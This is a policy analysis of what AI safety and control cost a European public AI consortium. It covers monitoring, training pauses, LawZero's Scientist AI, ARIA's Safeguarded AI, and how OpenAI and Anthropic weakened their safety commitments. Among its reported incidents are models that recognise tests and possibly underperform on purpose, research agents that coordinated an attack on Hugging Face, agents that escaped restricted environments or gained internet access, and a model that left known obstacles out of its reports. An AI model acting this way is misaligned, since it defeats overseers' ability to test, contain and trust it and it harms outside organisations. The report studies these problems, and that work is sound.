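Developers cannot observe how a model behaves when it is unobserved, so they look for signs that it treats tests differently from ordinary work. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Both measures cover only what the model writes down, so a model that recognises a test without mentioning it would appear to behave consistently.

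The newest models do worse here too. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Astra was more likely than earlier models to change its written reasoning when it knew someone was grading it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

Zvi suspects that this awareness already distorts results. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Another evaluator, SecureBio, found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Zvi's best explanation is that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. But the evaluators may have measured different skills, and the published results do not settle the question.

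The most troubling gap for a consortium that promises human-controllable AI is that its model might behave well only in tests. If it did, even excellent published results on scope and shutdown would mean little.

### What safety costs in performance and computing power

Making AI safer can reduce its performance, divert computing power and staff from other research, or cause delays. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports the best-known early measurement of these effects, a loss of performance. Ouyang and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-3 on people's examples and ratings to produce InstructGPT. The retrained models became worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax and recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training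 text into the retraining.

The alignment tax was small compared with the benefit. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Retraining the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But InstructGPT mainly learned to do what users asked, so it's a poor guide to how large the tax would be for restrictions that users would rather avoid.

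Later results are mixed. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests lowered their accuracy on reasoning problems. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues reduced all ten alignment failures without a clear loss of general ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models while handling harmful ones more safely. In November, however, the company adjusted when GPT-6.2 Astra would refuse high-risk requests, because the model had become easier to manipulate. It also planned to reserve the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals for a small approved group, leaving security companies outside that group with a less useful product.

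Keeping a model's reasoning readable can also take more computing power. Guan and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one while being easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power to reach the same answer.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, though the proportion varied widely between tasks. The company required the system for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) and all evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as Sol. It later extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools.

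At that rate, work that needs 100 units of computing power needs 120 when it is monitored. If a developer monitors half of its work, its total computing use rises by 10%. If EFAI monitored all its work this way, about 83 million of its 100 million processor-hours a year would be left for the work itself. Less capable models may need less monitoring, so a consortium that starts behind could postpone some of the extra computing until it nears the frontier.

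These figures don't include the engineers' work. OpenAI moved its research workloads one by one into more secure environments and says that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not quantified either. A small laboratory would probably find this work more burdensome than the monitoring, because building a secure environment takes about the same skill regardless of how many models run in it.

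### What the pauses of 2026 cost

The July breach came from research models that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI began training them in May and June, mostly in settings where it intended to isolate the agents from one another, but a message board emerged among them. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

In its research clusters, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August and, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, restarted on the 28th.

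A further pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the most capable models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had barred internet access and set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found unknown flaws that let them leave their restricted environments, and OpenAI says it repaired those flaws. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that its monitors would detect.

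During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new Astra, depending on the planned October date.

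The table compares these delays with competitors' launches, as reported by the Hindustan Times, 9to5Mac, Bloomberg, Reuters, 9to5Google and Zvi.

| What OpenAI held back | Time lost | Competitors' launches in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks between 20 July and 18 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6 |
| Its largest planned training run | At least ten days, until 28 August | DeepSeek's experimental V4 Flash |
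| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 17 to 47 days, until 17 November | Gemini 4 Carbon |

Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. The pause did not keep it from releasing Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

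In the 73 days after it discovered the breach, OpenAI lost about 25 days of training on its most advanced models. Yet it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, reported another new model on 29 September, while the training pause was still in force. On 26 October the company published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a further model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A large company has several models at different stages, so it can keep selling while training stops, and the effects appear months later. A consortium with one model in development would have nothing to release during a pause.

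OpenAI's closest rival also paused, and the two companies were still about level in November, so the year doesn't show what would have happened if only one of them had paused. That company might have fallen behind. The pauses were also short compared with the several weeks or months that leads have usually lasted, so they provide little evidence of how far behind a six-month delay would leave a company.

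OpenAI spent most of the time on security. It isolated its systems, extended its monitoring and repaired flaws, which a company can do in weeks. Its models' behaviour improved less. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI released it even though poor reporting was one of its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

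### Whether control pays for itself

A consortium could afford these costs more easily if customers paid extra for control. The best argument that they would pay is that some safety failures are also product failures. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts wants the agent to stay within its instructions and report its mistakes. OpenAI advertises Astra's judgement as a reason to delegate more work to it.

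The Centre for Future Generations uses a 26% adoption figure to argue for trustworthy systems, but the figure originally supported a claim about buyers' trust in AI, not about the systems themselves. In its 2025 blueprint for a CERN for AI, the Centre wrote that organisations that trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it, and linked the claim to a survey by the consultancy Deloitte.

The survey supports neither version well. *Europeans are optimistic about generative AI*, by Corduneanu, Winters and Horton, reports the answers of 30,252 consumers and employees in 11 European countries in the summer of 2024. The respondents were individuals answering questions about generative AI in general, so the survey cannot show whether a more reliable product wins customers from a less reliable one. The article's text does not include a 26% adoption figure.

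Such a figure could be derived from its survey data. Of all respondents, 44% had used generative AI and 22% knew of it but had not used it. Its results were considered reliable by 57% of the first group and 33% of the second. Across these two groups, about 78% of the people who thought AI reliable had used it, compared with 56% of the others. People who trusted AI were therefore 38% more likely to have used it.

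That does not mean trust made them use it. People may come to trust a tool because they use it, or young and well-educated people may be more inclined to do both. Corduneanu and colleagues also raise the possibility of confirmation bias. They cite another Deloitte survey in which 36% of users, but only 25% of non-users, wrongly believed that generative AI is always accurate, so some of the extra trust among users was mistaken.

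Other surveys have the same weakness. Deloitte's *Trust ID Workforce AI Report Q4 2025* (2025) found that employees with high trust in their employer's AI were 3.3 times more likely to use it daily. Tech Monitor describes a Deloitte survey of nearly 2,000 business and technology leaders, in which those who took extensive steps to build trust more often reported achieving most of the benefits they expected. But well-run companies may both take such steps and get more out of AI. Trust may also not follow reliability. SAS, which sells AI software, found in its *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025) that organisations trusted generative AI more than older kinds, despite generative AI's known errors.

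A better test would offer buyers two systems that differed in how well people could control them, and vary the price. A buyer who understood the difference should pay extra for better control, up to the cost of a harmful failure times the reduction in its probability. If better control prevented one $10,000 mistake in every 10,000 tasks, it would be worth $1 a task. The figure could be much higher for a hospital or a bank, and would be close to zero for someone drafting an email.

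Buyers will notice if an agent deletes the wrong files, but they can't easily tell whether its reasoning can be monitored or whether it behaves differently in tests than in normal use. Outside evaluators could supply that information, but it would influence purchases only if buyers believed the evaluators and cared about the findings.

Some of the harm also falls on people who did not buy the AI. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. An organisation has no say in the price of an agent that enters its systems without permission, so buyers and sellers will spend too little on preventing such harm. Governments have good reason to pay the difference, but a consortium would then need subsidies for its safety work even if its products sold well.

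## Leading with a different kind of AI system

A consortium that cannot match the leading companies' budgets could try to lead by developing a kind of AI that is easier to control from the start. If this worked, safety might cost less than it does when developers add monitors and restrictions to finished models. Two publicly funded programmes have tried versions of this approach, but neither has produced a frontier system. Scientist AI is a design for a system that makes predictions but has no goals, and Safeguarded AI is a British programme based on mathematical proof.

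### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Today's models can acquire goals because developers train them to imitate people and then reward them for achieving results. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but its only action would be to answer questions with probabilities, and its training would give it no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

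The design has two parts. The first, the world model, proposes theories about what causes what. It gives each theory a weight according to Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight, so the world model gives more weight to short theories that fit the evidence. It also keeps every plausible theory instead of selecting one.

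The second part, the inference machine, answers questions. If the weights add up to one, the probability of an answer Y to a question X is

P(Y | X) = sum over all theories of [weight × P(Y | X, theory)].

No computer can add up every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum. It can train on imaginary cases that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page, although playing well takes a large network. A network can learn from games generated from the rules, without records of human games. If the same is true of the world in general, Scientist AI would need much less real data than a language model does.

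The proposed training method uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce each option with probability proportional to its score. Ordinary reward training can settle on a single high-scoring option and ignore others that are nearly as good, which in a safety system might include a theory that predicts a disaster.

Scientist AI would also distinguish what is true from what people write. If its data contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would treat this as evidence that someone wrote the sentence, then separately estimate whether the claim is true, allowing for the writer's possible motives.

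### Keeping goals out

A system that only answers questions can still influence the world. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money, and a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make forecasts that bring about what they predict. Scientist AI would therefore learn from fixed data, with no feedback on what happened after it answered. It would keep no memory between questions, and users could ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

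A theory could also contain a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because a goal makes the theory longer. Ten extra bits would make the theory 1,024 times less probable, and a complicated plan would need far more bits. But this calculation applies to the theories' exact weights, which the neural network only approximates.

The world model may also have to represent the goals of real people. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio does not explicitly define the model's scope, so it may include human social and mental life. The model would almost certainly need to include this if the system had to predict whether an action would harm someone. A system without goals of its own would then contain detailed models of agents that have goals. Bengio and colleagues say that unintended agency needs more research.

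### A check on agents

Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail that examines another AI's proposed actions before they take effect. It would list the plausible meanings of a safety rule, then estimate the probability that an action breaks the rule under each meaning. If the overall risk was too high, it would block the action.

Suppose an agent proposes deleting old files to free up disk space, and the rule is not to destroy anything its users need. The figures below are invented.

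| Possible meaning of "need" | Weight | Chance that the action breaks the rule | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users rely on the files today | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Users may want the files later | 20% | 2% | 0.40% |
| The law requires users to keep the files | 10% | 30% | 3.00% |

The total risk is about 3.5%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the deletion. A system that used only the most likely meaning would estimate a risk of 0.1% and allow the deletion. A stricter guardrail could block any action that is dangerous under even one plausible meaning.

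The guardrail can still miss a danger that none of its theories predicts. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving it every existing scientific theory to consider, which would help only with dangers that scientists already understand.

They also say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which weakens the case that this approach avoids the need to outspend companies. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio wants to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. The saving would last only through the research stage. Running the guardrail could also be expensive. If checking an action took as much computing power as choosing it, the guardrail would double the cost of the agent's work, whereas OpenAI estimated that its monitors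 added about 20%.

More computing power should bring the inference machine's answers closer to the correct probabilities, and the world model can supply unlimited practice cases. Bengio and colleagues count this as an advantage because a stronger system would also be more trustworthy. But it also makes accuracy depend on computing power, the resource a consortium is most likely to lack.

### What LawZero has built

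LawZero began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million, or just over C$160 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

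If LawZero spent the whole sum on chips at the price implied by Europe's gigafactory plan, it could buy roughly 1,400 to 3,700 of them. Its method would have to be at least 27 times as efficient to match the 100,000 processors that xAI was using in 2024. A method that learned from much less data might provide part of that gain, but nobody has shown that Scientist AI would.

LawZero also chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Most of its announced funding now comes from two governments, whose ministers describe the project partly as a way to strengthen national sovereignty.

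So far LawZero has produced research but no working Scientist AI. In late November 2026, its *Research* web page listed three papers, including the 2025 proposal and a non-technical overview of a newer version of the design, in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator checks them. The overview also names two of the safeguards. "Contextualization" rewrites training data to separate facts from people's statements about them, and "consequence invariance" prevents training from giving the system feedback on the effects of its answers.

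The third paper reports an experiment that disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters at one sentence, either by masking part of the activity or by adding random noise. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell masking from noise. Developers sometimes use masking during training, so a model might be able to recognise that it is in training. This result is useful for studying whether models behave differently in tests, but it provides little evidence about whether Scientist AI would work.

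The main technical gap is scale. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 paper that researchers had tried these ways of generating theories only in narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than frontier models. As a first step, they plan to retrain an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. That would produce a guardrail sooner, but the model would still imitate people, which the full design is meant to avoid.

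### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It also uses a world model, but this one is a mathematical description of a particular system, such as a power grid. A safety specification defines acceptable behaviour, for example by limiting how much an AI controller may raise the probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing. A verifier then checks a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that the controller meets the specification.

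One kind of certificate is a function V that gives every state of the grid a number of zero or more. Suppose V is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and its expected value never rises from one moment to the next. Then

probability of ever reaching a dangerous state ≤ V(starting state).

If the function V starts at 0.001, the risk is at most 0.1%, however long the grid runs. An AI system can do the difficult work of finding such a function, and a small, trusted program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

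The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the model of the grid leaves out cyberattacks, the proof gives no protection against them. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, acknowledges that people will have to examine these assumptions especially carefully. Bengio and colleagues raise a related objection, that a complete list of unacceptable behaviour would be impossibly long. Scientist AI would deal with this by considering several meanings of a rule, but would not offer the certainty of a proof. ARIA's method is better suited to a power grid, which engineers can describe in equations, than to a general assistant.

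### Why ARIA changed direction

ARIA's original 2024 plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. This was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs. ARIA has since given up much of it.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. Frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to its verification tools.

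It then dropped a planned funding call for industrial applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is now less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient to AI.

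ARIA is spending £22 million on eight new projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware already in wide use. The projects include work on the code on millions of Android devices and on ways to contain AI agents. The best evidence for the approach is still HACMS, an earlier American military programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Proofs for larger systems have usually taken too much work, and ARIA hopes AI will reduce that work.

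This is the closest thing so far to a test of the strategy, and the result counts against developing separate AI systems. General models improved so fast that within two years ARIA no longer had a reason to train specialised ones. Its verification tools, however, become more useful as general models get better at writing proofs. ARIA will publish the tools as open source, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train models with them. That could give ARIA influence over how those companies work, but it would also make their models more capable.

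### Europe's choice of research

The Centre for Future Generations recommends spreading money across several ambitious research programmes on neglected problems, because a few large successes could make up for many failures. A central institute would develop trustworthy general-purpose models, while programme directors ran fixed-term projects elsewhere in Europe. Most early spending could go to trustworthiness, and more would go to applications as that research succeeded. The Centre also suggests building location tracking and privacy-preserving monitoring into AI chips, which could help countries verify future agreements.

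If such a portfolio had ten projects, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65%. But ARIA's experience suggests that several projects could become unnecessary at once if frontier models improve faster than expected.

The Centre wanted the EU's RAISE programme to host the institute. The Commission instead made RAISE a virtual institute, as ITPro's *Will the future of AI be made in Europe?* reports. EFAI would have its own laboratory, but its chosen subjects are narrower than the Centre's and less concerned with safety. They include physical world models, simulation and new learning methods.

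A physical world model, as Libnanews explains, is designed to predict how a scene will change after an action. Bengio's world model instead evaluates theories about the causes of events. Simulation could let scientists compare hypotheses before using expensive equipment.

Safety does not appear to be an explicit aim of EFAI, though its managers could choose to study it. Libnanews' detailed account of the launch does not mention safety or human control. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* emphasises technological independence and research beyond today's language models.

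A physical world model can help an AI agent predict the results of its actions and plan further ahead. This makes the agent more useful and possibly more dangerous, but does not by itself make it easier to control. AMI Labs, a Paris company founded by former Meta researcher Yann LeCun, is developing such models for robots, factories and healthcare. It says it wants its systems to be controllable and safe.

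AMI Labs' funding also weakens the claim that EFAI would support work too far from the market to attract investors. According to IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, about as much as EFAI's first-phase resources, which are not all cash. EFAI would have at least one well-funded competitor in this field from the start, in the city where EFAI was launched.

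### Whether a new method could keep the lead

A new method would have to be competitive and hard to copy to give a consortium a lasting lead. Making it hard to copy conflicts with openness, since outsiders can judge a safety method better if they can inspect it, but inspection also helps them copy it. Rivals can follow quickly, as when DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI introduced the idea. If LawZero's method were 27 times as efficient as its rivals', it could match a company with 27 times as many chips, but the company would regain its full advantage once it adopted the method.

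Supporters can reply that being copied is a success if it makes rivals safer. That is reasonable for a consortium that wants influence, but not for one that depends on income from being ahead. Staff experience and unpublished techniques might delay imitation by some months. The delay could be longer if companies do not want to give up agents, which are central to what they sell.

Customers may also not want a system without agency. OpenAI sells Astra partly on its ability to take over work, whereas a system that gives probabilities leaves people to decide what to do and then do it. Bengio and colleagues reply that science does not always need agents, citing AI that predicts protein shapes. Scientist AI could also suggest which experiments people could run to reduce uncertainty most.

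Scientist AI could support a valuable business in medicine or materials, though probably a smaller one than general-purpose agents would. If it were used as a guardrail for agents, it would benefit from demand for them instead of competing with them. Its most obvious customers would then be AI companies, some of which already build their own monitors.

A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carries out the answer and includes the result in the next question. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers. This could work while the consortium controlled the computers, but anyone who had the model's weights could run it without the second copy, so an open-weight Scientist AI would lose one of its main protections. Bengio and colleagues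 accept that laws and treaties are needed as well as technical measures.

They also suggest that turning a Scientist AI into an agent, with its guardrails in place, could be a good starting point for safer agents. This would make the product easier to sell, but it would also bring back some of the risks of agency and leave the consortium competing directly with the largest companies.

The strategy could succeed without a secret method if buyers or regulators insisted on controllable AI. A rule that limited the probability of serious harm would favour developers who could calculate a credible upper bound on it. The rule would help the consortium less if ordinary models with good monitors could also comply. Regulators are unlikely to require systems to meet a standard that no frontier system has met, so the consortium would probably need an expensive demonstration before the rule could help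 it.

Formal verification may create this demand sooner in software. A buyer cannot easily tell whether a model behaves differently in tests than in use, but can run a small program to check a proof. The buyer would also need to know that the proof applies to the product it received, which Ammann lists among the programme's unsolved problems. It would also need to know that the specification covers the failures it cares about, and ARIA is still developing tools to help people with this.

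## How safety commitments fared at companies in the race

A consortium would have to keep its safety promises through years of competition, whatever kind of AI it built. No public laboratory has had to do this at the frontier. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, three companies whose founders were worried about the dangers of AI. Each adopted rules or a structure to stop its future managers from putting speed first. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier, and both have since loosened the rules that would have put them at the greatest disadvantage in a race.

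### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders wanted AI to benefit humanity and expected this to be easier for a laboratory that did not need to earn a return.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

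Under the same charter, OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough, which gave it a reason to keep racing. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to building AGI. The promise could therefore take effect only if OpenAI's own leaders decided that a rival met both conditions.

By 2019 OpenAI needed more money for computing power than donors would give, so it created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, presents the cap and the promise to assist other organizations as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. But a cap of 100 times left investors with most of the usual reasons to want fast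 growth.

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days. The dispute was not openly about safety, but the board discovered that legal control of a laboratory gives it little power if the staff and the main supplier of computing power side with management.

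In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised again, becoming a public benefit corporation, which can weigh a public purpose against profit. Ordinary shares replaced the capped ones, removing the limit on profit. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board. In return for accepting the plan, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety. This gave officials outside the company a safety commitment to hold it to.

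OpenAI's stated mission changed too. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that OpenAI deleted almost all of the statement in 2024, leaving no mention of safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the loss of the word "safely" to the restructuring. A mission statement's wording probably has little effect on daily work, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI became less careful.

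The promise to step aside matters more. OpenAI published new principles without it in April 2026, as Euronews (2026) reported. Earlier that month, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. This is a serious reason for the change, because the old promise could have concentrated AGI in a single project. But OpenAI could have kept the promise for rivals that also planned to share AGI broadly. OpenAI dropped it when Anthropic was close to the lead, so it never had to say whether a safety-focused competitor qualified.

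### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic. That month Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. OpenAI did not publish figures that could have confirmed or refuted this report.

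The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not what it would have later. If the company's total grew 3.5-fold a year, the rate at which the Centre for Future Generations says development costs rise, that fifth would be about 6% of the total after one year and less than 2% after two. Even if OpenAI had kept its word, the team's share would have shrunk quickly as the models it had to control became more powerful.

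### Anthropic's case for being in front

Several OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the reasoning behind the company as a "Race to the Top", in which other developers can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and may copy its practices to compete for staff and customers. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

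Amodei admits that although Anthropic can influence other companies more if it leads, leading also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Anthropic has been less modest about this in the past. Zvi's list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei now accepts the company could have handled better.

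Anthropic has at least shown that a safety-focused developer can build a leading model and pay its way. In September 2026, its Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index, with 58 points. A month earlier, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is more than 60 times the resources of EFAI's entire first phase. But Anthropic got there by selling its models and raising private money, and many of its first employees had already built frontier models at OpenAI.

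Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both. If safety practices at the "top" are still far from adequate, as he believes, improving practices does too little good to justify faster development. The evidence that development is faster is fairly good. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But nobody can measure how much worse other companies' safety practices would be without Anthropic, so it is hard to compare the benefit to safety with the harm from faster development.

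### From a pledge to a condition

A body of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the right to choose most of Anthropic's board. The company's more specific safeguard was its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

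Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The table lists the main changes, and four of the six revisions in it both loosened and tightened the policy.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | It lengthened the interval between full tests from three months to six | It added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | It stopped promising to define the next safety level's tests before reaching the present level | It added a threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes |
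| 2.2, May 2025 | It excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security must stop | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It made its pledge to delay depend on competitors | It required regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | It let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It limited guaranteed access to unredacted risk reports to 200 employees | It required itself to disclose every redaction |

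The May 2025 change is the easiest to view with suspicion, because eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the security standard it had just narrowed. Anthropic said that the main danger at that level came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. That may be true, but a company that adjusts a standard shortly before having to meet it will struggle to convince outsiders.

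Version 3.0 made the largest change. In place of an unconditional pledge, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has three commitments that depend on competitors. The strictest applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research) and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic would then need a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, and would delay development and deployment as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

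If instead all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them, and to delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily to delay.

These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would have no duty to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider doing so. Yet this is the most likely case. Leading models have typically stayed in front for about seven weeks, and their margins are often too small to measure reliably, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. Anthropic's condition for delaying resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team takes only as much care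 as its lead allows.

Anthropic's governance puts some limits on this freedom. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to risks that other developers create anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve its risk report. But the board can also change the policy, and to do that it only has to consult the Trust.

### Whether anyone had promised to pause

The revision led to an argument about what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committing to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

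A reader replied by quoting an earlier description of such policies, which said developers would delay "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The reader thought it would be odd if that secretly meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Both sides are partly right, because the policy did contain the warning, but much of the trust Anthropic earned came from people who took the pledge at face value.

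Anthropic changed its policy partly because it did not want to pause alone while careless rivals continued. GovAI reports a second reason, which is easier to test. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to say it had crossed one.

Events in November 2026 give this second reason some support. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration of its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, which requires progress at twice the normal rate, with AI plausibly causing much of the increase. It based the declaration on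 the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress, since it did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold.

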